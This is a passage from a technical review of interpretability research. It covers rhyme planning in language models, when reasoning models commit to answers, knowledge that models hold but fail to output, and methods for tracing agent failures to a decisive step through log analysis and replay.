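To plan a rhyme in a couplet, a model has to keep the plan for a whole line. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Both the last word and the words leading to it changed, so this example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But Maar and colleagues point out that the study covers only a few examples from one model, and that outsiders cannot repeat it because the model is closed.

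Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Google's much smaller Gemma-2 2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes, but they found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Features for the rhyme's sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", seem to have combined to produce "habit" only at the last word. Nobody could tell from the two lines alone that only Claude had planned its rhyme.

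Hanna and Ameisen found another process in the larger Qwen-3 models. These models start the second line with little planning. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line ending make the models attend back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound. When the researchers strengthened these features early in the second line, the rhyme came more than two tokens too soon.

They also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of a different rhyme. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for their ordinary rhymes, so there was forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the lines written with and without this change, then had the altered model finish both sets. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each, so the earlier words in the lines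 written with the change had not made that rhyme any more likely.

Maar and colleagues, by contrast, describe implicit planning as universal. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. They deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to complete what was left. Every model restored the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have led towards it. They also steered models towards a new rhyme at the last word of the first line. The resulting second lines led towards the new rhyme nearly as well as ordinary lines led towards theirs.

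A difference between the two tests may explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept the new rhyme active, so the model could find the rhyme without help from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both aids, which makes their test better at detecting slight preparation. The Qwen models may prepare for a rhyme a little without depending on that preparation.

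The position of the intervention matters too. Any method of rhyming depends on the last word of the first line, so changing the model's activity there should change the rhyme even if the model uses that word only when choosing the rhyme. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has carried the rhyme forward.

*Where's the Plan?* compares these two positions in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word, and in the largest model of each family they were clearly more accurate there than at the first word of the second line. The researchers also used pairs of prompts, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activity at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results of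 copying all layers at once.

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. Copying just its most effective layer changed the rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. In Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, the probes found information that the models did not use. Attention may have copied it to the line break from the word before, without any later layer using it.

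In Gemma-3 27B, no single attention head had a measurable effect, but replacing the output of five heads together changed the rhyme 46% of the time. To isolate the route from the last word through those heads to the line break, the researchers changed only the last word's activity, recorded the five heads' resulting output at the line break, and inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% when they copied the whole layer, so the route reproduced about 90% of the whole-layer effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The estimate of the route's share is imprecise because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and results for individual pairs at the most effective layer ranged from 40% to 90%.

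Because models rhyme in different ways, a failed rhyme could have a different source in each. In Gemma-3 27B, one would check the five attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. In Qwen-3 14B, one would check whether the model attended to the first line in time to rhyme with it.

Planning seems to involve more than one mechanism, even within one model. Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads carried most of the effect of steering on rhymes in four couplets by Gemma-2 9B. The same heads contributed little when the model chose "a" or "an" before an answer.

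### How far ahead does written reasoning look?

A model's written reasoning may not describe how it reached its answer. One way to check is to find out when its answer became fixed.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from each point in its reasoning. One of their 12 tasks asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. For Qwen3-32B, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit. The probability then rose to 0.94. The model could not do the task without written reasoning, which fits the idea that it found the answer by counting.

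Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the coming tokens of the reasoning, using a smaller model trained on these tasks. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time. For later tokens, this was true only on tasks with very regular reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probes found early signs of the answer, but these were less accurate than the model's answers when it skipped the reasoning. The researchers did not change the model's internal activity, so their results do not show whether the model used those early signs. The model may also plan further ahead in a form that their probes missed.

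Other studies find that models often commit to an answer early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. A probe could usually predict the final answer just before the reasoning began, with a score above 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. On logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most, the scores were lower, at 0.69 to 0.88.

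The researchers then steered the models towards the opposite answer as the models wrote. This changed the answer more often than steering in an unrelated direction did. In one case, a model justified its new answer by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model's premises were true but its conclusion did not follow from them.

The invented fact about Messi suggests that the model fitted its reasoning to an answer it already favoured. A wrong conclusion from true premises could have a simpler cause. Cox and colleagues kept steering until the model had written its answer, so the steering may have changed that last token directly. An early answer can also change during the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers on one of the four tasks.

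In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues report similar results for decisions about whether to call a tool. They could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the changed decision.

*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can abstain from acting, reports the opposite. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe predicted the decision no better than a classifier that used only the text, with scores of 0.64 to 0.68. By the end, the probe's score rose to 0.976. Some of that increase may come from the probe picking up what the model had just written.

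The point at which a model commits to an answer seems to depend on the task, particularly on whether the model can reach an answer without working through the steps. This complicates diagnosing a bad chain of reasoning by looking for its first false statement. In the Messi example, the first false statement is the claim about basketball, but the failure began with the steering that made the model favour the wrong answer.

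### Planning towards the wrong answer

A model can also plan successfully for the wrong thing. Nainani and colleagues looked for this in programs written by two versions of Gemma-2 2B, the base model and one trained to follow instructions. They began with 60 programming tasks that the instruction-trained version solved. By their criteria, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11, and they did not classify the rest either way.

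The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, all six would have been on planned tasks only about 1% of the time. This suggests that the base model had particular trouble with planned tasks, though it does not show that bad plans caused every failure.

In two cases, the researchers traced the failure to a plan. One task was to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with $n$ layers:

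$$T(n) = \frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}.$$

Both versions had features that promoted the "2" in this formula. The base model also had features that promoted a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula $1+2(n-1)$. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, so this intervention both identified a competing plan and repaired the failure.

The other task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The instruction-trained version planned to sort the digits, while the base model planned towards "max" and never sorted them. Suppressing the "sort" features in the instruction-trained version made it fail in the same way. This shows that it needed the sorting plan, but the researchers did not repair the base model by giving it that plan.

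A single token describes a plan only roughly. Both the correct and the incorrect formula contain a "2", so a feature that promotes "2" does not show which formula the model is planning to use. Nainani and colleagues also found features that met their criteria even though most of the tokens those features promoted were unrelated to the task.

### Plans longer than a word

Nearly all these experiments concern a single planned token, a rhyme or a choice between two answers. Hanna and Ameisen, however, also looked for plans for short phrases. They used rhyming couplets to find features that promoted a particular word, such as "night", before the model was due to write it. When they activated such features in the middle of simple stories, the model sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "in the night". But even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the results contained the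 word, made sense and had earlier text adapted to fit the word.

The open models in these experiments have at most 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size within one model family. Extrapolating from that, larger models might plan further ahead. The planning mechanism may also differ in larger models, as it did between Gemma-3 27B and the larger Llama model.

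None of these studies has found an internal plan with several steps, such as checking flight times, then baggage rules, then discounts. Such a plan may have no single word to trace back from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting instead from a pattern of activity that represents a whole action, such as refusing a request. They think this is possible with existing methods, but few published studies have tried it.

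## Did the model have the answer and fail to deliver it?

In some of the dog sentences, the Qwen-3 models already represented the number "1" when they wrote "are", but too weakly to affect the verb. Other failures may follow the same pattern, where the model contains the right answer but outputs a different one. The answer may be present in the activity of the failed run, or the fact may be stored in the parameters but not retrieved during that run.

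### Translation as the last step

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 models translate single words, such as "fleur" from French to Chinese. They applied the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent, "flower", had noticeable probability. Then the probability of the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end.

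If a model works out a word's meaning before putting it into the requested language, it could get the meaning right and still fail to produce the right word. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, measured how often this happens. They asked two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya-23 and Llama-3.1, to translate 400 common words in Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. At each of the last ten layers, the researchers used the logit lens to read off a word and looked it up in word lists for all 36 languages.

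A word counted as understood if any layer before the last gave its meaning in any language except the source language. For example, when Spanish "lento" (slow) was due to become Uzbek "sekin", the third-last layer gave the Vietnamese word for slow, which counts. If $N_{\text{mid}}$ words pass this test and $N_{\text{final}}$ come out correctly, the share of failures due to translation is

$$\frac{N_{\text{mid}} - N_{\text{final}}}{400 - N_{\text{final}}}.$$

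If a model understood 300 of 400 words and translated 100 correctly, 200 of its 300 failures (67%) would be translation failures. The table shows averages over all target languages.

| Source language | Aya-23 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Hindi | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 17.5% | 52.1% |
| Average | 49.6% | 59.4% |

Translation caused most of the failures in 65% of language pairs for Aya-23 and 78% for Llama-3.1. Telugu is the exception for Aya-23, because most of the model's failures on Telugu words began with reading the input. Its middle layers reached the right meaning for only 25.3% of Telugu words, compared with 84.6% of Spanish ones.

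The target language affected the final answer more than it affected the middle layers. Both models wrote German, Italian and Portuguese well and Tamil and Swahili badly, but when starting from Spanish or Hindi they usually reached the right meaning for both groups of languages. The share of failures due to translation was highest from Spanish into Catalan for Aya-23 (82.3%) and from Spanish into Marathi for Llama-3.1 (91.1%). On four language pairs, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached the right meaning about as often as the smaller one and wrote the right word more often, but translation still accounted for a large share of its failures.

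The scoring probably exaggerates the contrast between languages. A final answer had to exactly match a word on the list for one language. The lists average 9.8 accepted words per concept in German and 12.9 in Russian, but only 2.3 in Marathi, 1.4 in Catalan and 1 in Amharic, so a correct Catalan synonym could easily count as a failure. The middle layers, however, had several chances to match a word in any of 35 languages.

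It is also unclear whether these models had the full answer. A model may represent "cat" without ever having learned the Marathi word, which is part of the answer, and the measure counts this as a translation failure too. One could check by asking the model to translate the Marathi word into English. If it can, it has learned the word and fails only to produce it.

An English word in a middle layer doesn't show that the model translates from English, either. Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent concepts in a form that is closer to English than to other languages. English made up 48.5% of the correct middle-layer words in Llama-3.1 and 30.7% in Aya-23, whose training was more multilingual. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) found Japanese among the active languages while Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, although English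 was still the strongest. Bafna and colleagues did not change any internal activity, so their study shows that the right meaning was readable but doesn't show whether the final layers were using it.

### A probe that outscored the model

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of failure in planning puzzles. Each puzzle describes a situation and the available actions, with a question such as what an action would change or whether some state is reachable. The researchers gave Qwen3.5 models candidate answers to judge as valid or invalid, and trained a probe to make the same judgement from the models' internal activity. The probe was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models.

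The probe was right and the model wrong in 32.0% of cases, which Huang and colleagues call externalisation failure. Both were wrong in 18.0%. The other two entries in the table follow from these figures.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The probe is right 66% of the time and the model half the time, so if their errors were independent, the table's figures would be 33%, 33%, 17% and 17%, almost the same as the actual ones. Replacing the probe with a coin toss would still produce 25% in place of the 32%. The 32% therefore can't be read as the share of cases in which a model had the answer but failed to give it. These are averages over several tasks and models, though, and may hide a closer relationship between the probe's errors and the model's in some of them.

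The probe may have reached 66% because the models had worked out which answers were valid, or because the probe itself learned to work this out from information the models had only copied from the prompt. Three controls would help separate these explanations: training the probe on shuffled labels, comparing it with a predictor that uses only surface features of the puzzle, and testing it on a type of puzzle absent from its training. Huang and colleagues used all three on a different probe, which predicted how difficult a question was, but they report none for this one.

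The probe did best on questions about what an action changes, with 88% accuracy. On 45.0% of those questions, the probe was right and the model was wrong. But in a separate test with yes-or-no versions of the benchmark, models answered about 85% of such questions correctly. The two averages may not cover the same models, but they suggest that models can output much of what the probe found when the question is asked in another form.

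The researchers could check their categories in a later experiment, which put a complete list of reachable facts into the prompt. This raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on one task from 55.4% to 70.0%. They had predicted that the list would mainly help where both the probe and the model had been wrong, because the model presumably lacked the information in those cases. But the probe's results did not predict which failures the list would fix. The list corrected 14.3% of the cases where both had been wrong and 12.2% of the supposed externalisation failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

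### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A fact can also be in a model's parameters without appearing in the activity of a particular run. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested for this using only inputs and outputs, so they could include closed models. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where Oasis played its first gig.

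They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appears and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the article. Two asked for the club, and two reversed the question to ask for the band. They collected eight answers to each question and counted the question as passed if more than half of the gradable answers were right.

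By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without written reasoning, and 11–12% with it. In models trained to reason, written reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and at most 20% of those that did not seem to be stored.

The two standards differ, however. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passes all four. Suppose every test, of either kind, had an independent 90% chance of success. Then

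$$P(\text{stored}) = 1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99, \qquad P(\text{recalled}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

A third of the facts would appear stored but not recalled, even though both kinds of test were equally hard. The effect is smaller in practice because real results for the same fact are not independent, but it probably accounts for some of the gap. It may also inflate the difference between rare and popular facts, which for Gemini 3 Pro was 5 points in storage and 21 points in recall.

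The results for reverse questions are harder to explain this way. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9% of stored facts and the reverse ones for 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. A model that can pick Oasis from a list must have some link from the club to the band, unless it succeeds by eliminating the other options.

The gain from written reasoning is also evidence that the model had the answer, because reasoning adds no outside information. If the model names the right club after reasoning, it must have retrieved the fact or inferred it from others it had stored. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval because their questions do not require several steps. There is also no separate classifier that might have supplied the answer, as there is with a probe.

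### Repairing a failure from the inside

A researcher fits a probe's own parameters to the right answers. In a repair, the researcher instead changes some activity and lets the model's own layers turn it into an answer. If the right answer appears, those layers were able to use what they received. When all the injected activity comes from the failed run, the experimenter can't have brought the answer in from elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen's experiment on the dog sentences met this condition because it only strengthened number features that were already active.

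In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) attempted such repairs on two-step questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. For each of six Llama and Pythia models, they selected between 202 and 595 questions that the model got wrong even though it answered each step correctly on its own. *Patchscopes* (2024) had earlier tried to repair such failures by patching, but the model could answer both steps in only 46 of that paper's questions.

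Biran and colleagues' method, back-patching, runs the same prompt twice. In the second run, they overwrite the vector at an early layer $t$ with the vector from a later layer $s$ of the first run, at the same position:

$$h^{(t)} \leftarrow h^{(s)}, \qquad t < s.$$

The model then continues as usual. Back-patching produced the right answer for 32–66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. Biran and colleagues think the model often identifies Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the fact about Lennon's spouse. Back-patching returns the result to layers that do contain that fact.

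But a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, 39% of questions would seem repairable. The true share of accidental repairs would be lower because neighbouring pairs give similar results, but the main experiment didn't include a comparison with unrelated activity to measure it.

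The explanation is also less certain than the repair. In four of the models, the researchers found that Lennon first became readable at a later layer in failed questions than in successful ones, but in the other two it was slightly earlier. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models work through such steps in order. On four-step questions, they could often read the final answer from Llama 3 8B at an earlier layer than the result of the first step. They attribute failures to weak recall in the early layers or weak extraction of the answer later. If so, back-patching might work by repeating recall in the early layers. But they did not find the reversed order in two-step questions, the only kind Biran and colleagues tested.

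In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) avoided the search over layers by studying two Ouro models, which pass each token through the same stack of layers four times. A researcher can read a prediction after each pass, or loop. The models had to answer questions like "What color is in Bob's box?" from statements such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue". After the first loop, they answered nearly all one-step questions correctly but got 42% and 35% of the two-step ones wrong. By the third loop, they had corrected most of these errors.

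An attention head compares a query, which represents what to look for, with a key at each earlier position, and collects values from the positions that match. Mu and Wang copied the queries at the last position from the third loop into the first, in every layer and head, and did not change the keys and values at earlier positions. They set this procedure before the first run. Of the questions that the model got wrong after one loop but right after three, copying the queries corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. Copying queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, about what guessing among four colours would give.

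Mu and Wang tested whether the late queries carried the answer itself by using queries from a second scene in which Bob had a different box. The two models gave the second scene's answer in only 13% and 8% of cases. In 45% and 48%, they gave the colour that Bob's box in the second scene had in the first scene. So the queries often carried the result of the first step, "look in box D", and the models then looked up the colour themselves. In the larger model, about a third of the answers instead followed the position of a line in the text.

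This is better evidence of what the first loop lacked than a probe could give. In a similar experiment, copying the late keys and values of the relevant statements corrected only 26% and 33% of failures, so the statements were mostly usable already and the right query was missing. However, it would be wrong to say that the first loop had the answer, because the queries came from later computation.

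The repair was much weaker on questions based on real Wikipedia passages. It corrected 34% of failures in the larger model, compared with 19% for another question's queries, and made almost no difference in the smaller one. Mu and Wang also cite a 2026 study of the smaller model, which found that in two-step arithmetic a probe can read an intermediate result that the model does not use.

A repair can also involve training. *Back Attention* (2025) adds a component that lets lower layers use the activity of higher ones. This may improve a model, but the improvement is weaker evidence about an earlier failure, because the new parameters could learn something the original model never had.

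For the translation failures, a patching test could show whether the middle layers hold a usable meaning. A researcher could take the middle-layer vector from a failed translation into Marathi and insert it into a run that asks for English. If the model then writes "cat" more often than it does with a vector from an unrelated word, the middle layers held the meaning in a form that the later layers could use.

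### Ruling out token selection

A model may also give the right token the highest score, but token selection then picks a different one. You can check for this by comparing the first token where the answer went wrong with the model's top-ranked token at that point. If they differ, you can substitute the top-ranked token and let the model continue, taking the top-ranked token each time.

| Token in the output | Result of using the top-ranked token | Where to look |
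|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | The same text | The model's scores |
| Lower-ranked | A correct answer | Token selection |
| Lower-ranked | Another wrong answer | The model's scores, since correct selection would not have prevented the failure |

If the table points to token selection, the cause may be ordinary sampling, a format constraint or a bug. At temperature zero without constraints, the selection of a lower-ranked token is a sign of a bug, like the one in 2025 that sometimes excluded Claude's most probable token. At higher temperatures, one has to repeat the request and count how often the token appears. A token with a probability of 1% should appear about once in 100 trials. It would appear five or more times by chance in only about one of every 300 such sets of trials, so that would be good evidence of a fault in selection.

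The probabilities must describe the same request, and they should be taken before the program applies any constraint. The comparison also assumes that the server has not corrupted the scores.

Bafna and colleagues always took the top-ranked token, so random selection can't explain the translation failures they found. Huang and colleagues say in one part of their paper that the answers were sampled and in another that they were produced at temperature zero, so some of the model's wrong judgements may have been unlucky draws. Calderon and colleagues sampled at temperature one. If the right club has a probability of 40% and three wrong ones have 20% each, the model will usually fail their test, although always taking the top-ranked token would give the right answer. They report that their findings hold at other pass thresholds, which makes this less of a concern.

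Anyone running an open-weight model can save all the scores. An API that returns only a few likely tokens usually provides enough, because the comparison needs only the top-ranked token and the emitted one. Some APIs return no token probabilities, which is why Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 models. The best substitute then is to rerun the prompt at temperature zero, if the API allows it, but another wrong answer could still come from either the model's scores or a selection bug.

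## Can the cause be found when an agent fails over many steps?

Someone must find the token where an answer went wrong before they can check the model's scores there. An agent that repairs software may write thousands of tokens over dozens of steps, and the first visible error, such as a failing test, may come long after the mistake that led to it. Each action also changes what the model receives next, so if an agent opens the wrong file at step 5, step 6 may be a sensible response to that file.

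### The decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would turn failure into success. Let $\tau$ be the failed run, $\tau^{(t)}$ the same run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

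This applies the first section's definition of a cause to each step of a run and picks the earliest step that qualifies. The result depends on how the actions after the corrected step are treated. Zhang and colleagues assume that they become correct too, whereas in *HPFA*, Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026) have the model generate them again. Suppose an agent misreads a price at step 12 and forgets a required email at step 40. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, correcting step 12 also fixes step 40, so step 12 is decisive. If the model instead generates the later actions again and still forgets the email, correcting step 12 doesn't rescue the run. Correcting only step 40 doesn't either, because the price is still wrong, so the run has no decisive step.

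### Finding the step from a log

People usually look for the decisive step by reading the log. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failures by 127 systems in which several agents work together on research questions. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step, and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The researchers then tested language models on the same task in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best results in 2025 were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

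*DeFA*, a method by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), does considerably better by tracing how information passes between steps. It uses a language model for most of the work:

1. Link steps that depend on each other, such as a tool request and its result, or a retrieved value and the calculation that uses it.
2. Flag every step that may conflict with the task.
3. Trace each flagged step back to its sources and forward to its effects.
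4. Compare the resulting steps, judge whether correcting each one would have rescued the run, and choose one.

For long logs, the model receives one part in full and summaries of the rest. In one example, a browsing agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five shared films. The correct answer was six. The assistant had left *Demon Slayer* out of the comparison, although it was in the table. DeFA identified step 16 as the point of failure, as the experts had.

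The table shows DeFA's accuracy with three language models. Who&When Pro is a newer benchmark whose makers insert an error into a run, so they know where the error is.

| Model used by DeFA | Who&When, agent | Who&When, step | Pro, agent | Pro, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.5% | 48.9% | 79.8% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 70.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% | 77.7% |

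Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. When simply given the whole log, these models find the right step in 68–72% of the Pro cases, but only 15–18% of the Who&When cases. Log length also affects accuracy. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the right step only 17.2% of the time.

High accuracy can also come from a shortcut. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined customer-service runs in which the labelled step was usually near the end. Always naming the last step was right 88% of the time on one set and 96% on another.

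A log may also leave out the cause. The caching bug in Claude Code deleted the model's earlier reasoning from its input, so a log of the full conversation would have included reasoning the model could no longer see, and the model would have looked forgetful. A plan in the log is weak evidence of the cause, since agents often don't follow the plans they write.

### Replaying the run

A language model's judgment from a log about what caused a failure is an untested hypothesis. DeFA judges whether a correction would have rescued the run, but it doesn't make the correction and run the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log cannot distinguish a cause of failure from something that occurred alongside it. Testing the hypothesis requires restoring the state before the suspected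 step, correcting that step and letting the same agent continue.

One successful replay proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, therefore restart an agent many times from points along a failed run. They write $V(h_t)$ for its chance of success after step $t$, and measure the loss at that step as

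$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

If an agent's chance of success is 60% before a step and 10% after it, the step lowered that chance by 50 percentage points. Shen and colleagues measured these drops in 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on programming tasks and asked four OpenAI models to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The measured chance of success did not fall at 66% of the steps the models named. Two of the models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Some of those mistakes may have been real but harmless, in which case the first mistake in a log need not be the decisive one.

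These results don't show that 66% of the named steps did not cause the failures. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a true loss of 10 points would look like no loss about a third of the time. More fundamentally, $\Delta_t$ compares a step with what this agent usually does. Suppose the agent almost always skips an important document at step 5. Its chance of success might be 10% both before and after that step, so $\Delta_5$ is zero, yet making it read the document might raise the chance to 90%. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, step 5 could still be decisive.

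A test with an actual correction avoids this problem. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), Canale and Soulis asked 13 models to repair 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop by replacing one action. If the replacement at step $t$ is $a'$ and the original action was $a_t$, its score is

$$\rho = P(\text{success} \mid a') - P(\text{success} \mid a_t),$$

which they estimated by letting the agent continue five times from each. The second term is a placebo, and it matters a great deal. When they replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing would seem to work in more than a quarter of trials.

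The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points, and the weakest raised it by 32.3. No difference between two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five runs still failed after every model's repair, perhaps because they contained several independent mistakes. The last-step shortcut did badly here, since forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1.

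A repair can work even if it is not made at the decisive step. In one 44-step run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models corrected the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the original email. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five continuations, compared with none for the original action. Both repairs seem to help, but correcting the email was more reliable. The "earliest step" rule would still place the decisive step at step 34 or earlier.

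Some failures have no obvious decisive step. Two-thirds of the steps named in Shen and colleagues' study came from runs in which no single drop in the agent's chance of success accounted for half of the total loss. In these runs the agent's chances fell gradually, so naming one failing step is misleadingly precise.

### The cost and randomness of replay

Testing every step is expensive. If a run has $T$ steps and the tester restarts it $K$ times before each one, the agent may have to take about

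$$K\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

new steps. For a 60-step run with eight restarts at each point, that comes to 14,640. Shen and colleagues saved work by starting with widely spaced points and adding more where the chance of success changed, but still needed an average of 331 continuations per failed run.

Zhu and colleagues narrow the search by generating a successful run of the same task. They match equivalent steps in the two runs, work backwards from the successful answer to a step that both runs share, and test the later steps where the failed run differs. On a set of mathematics problems, correcting the step chosen this way produced a right answer in 64.6% of cases, compared with 30.9% and 27.3% for two earlier methods. However, they used only problems that the model had solved in some attempts and failed in others, and the rates include successes that would have come from trying again.

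The replay also has to start from the right state. Shen and colleagues re-executed the recorded commands and compared the results with the originals. The results matched for 74% of the runs they tried. They discarded the rest, which printed values that changed from one execution to the next.

An incomplete snapshot can go unnoticed because the copies restored from it can all share the same error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a benchmark whose simulated tools fail at random, using a fixed script instead of a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had omitted the program's place in its sequence of random numbers. When they restored that too, every copy matched the original. The differences never changed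 the final result in this experiment, but a real agent might respond differently to an unexpected tool failure. Testers should therefore compare replays with the original run as well as with each other.

Editing the log doesn't undo what the agent did to its environment. If the agent deleted a file at step 8 and the tester changes the log to show that it kept the file, the log will be false and the file will still be missing. The tester has to restart the run from a point before the deletion.

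Hosted models' outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, so one can only compare their success rates over many continuations. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed.

### Inside a model that looks for the failing step

Because replay is expensive, it would be useful to identify the failing step more accurately from logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models hold more information about the failing step than their answers reveal. The study used seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and the Who&When logs.

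They first trained probes on the model's activity at the end of each step and chose the step with the highest score. They then looked for two kinds of attention head. "Locator" heads gave most of their attention to the labelled step when the model was about to answer. "Writer" heads pushed most strongly towards the step number the model gave. In some cases, the locator heads attended to the right step but the model answered with a different one.

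To link the two, the researchers let up to five locators vote for a step and added a push towards that step's number to the writers' outputs:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v_i\rVert}\,v_i.$$

Here $z_i$ is the output of writer $i$, $z$ is the combined output of all heads in its layer, $v_i$ is the direction that raises the chosen number's score, and $\beta$ sets the strength. The table shows step accuracy averaged over the seven models, using the best of three prompts for each.

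| Logs | Best prompt | Linked heads | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 9 steps on average | 18.1% | 31.1% | 42.6% |
| Long, 29 steps on average | 8.2% | 21.4% | 24.0% |

Linking the heads raised accuracy by about 13 points on both kinds of log and helped all seven models. Judging from the percentages, the test sets had only 63 short and 28 long logs, so the results for individual models are imprecise. Larger closed models did better when simply asked to name the step. GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 52% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 39% of the long ones.

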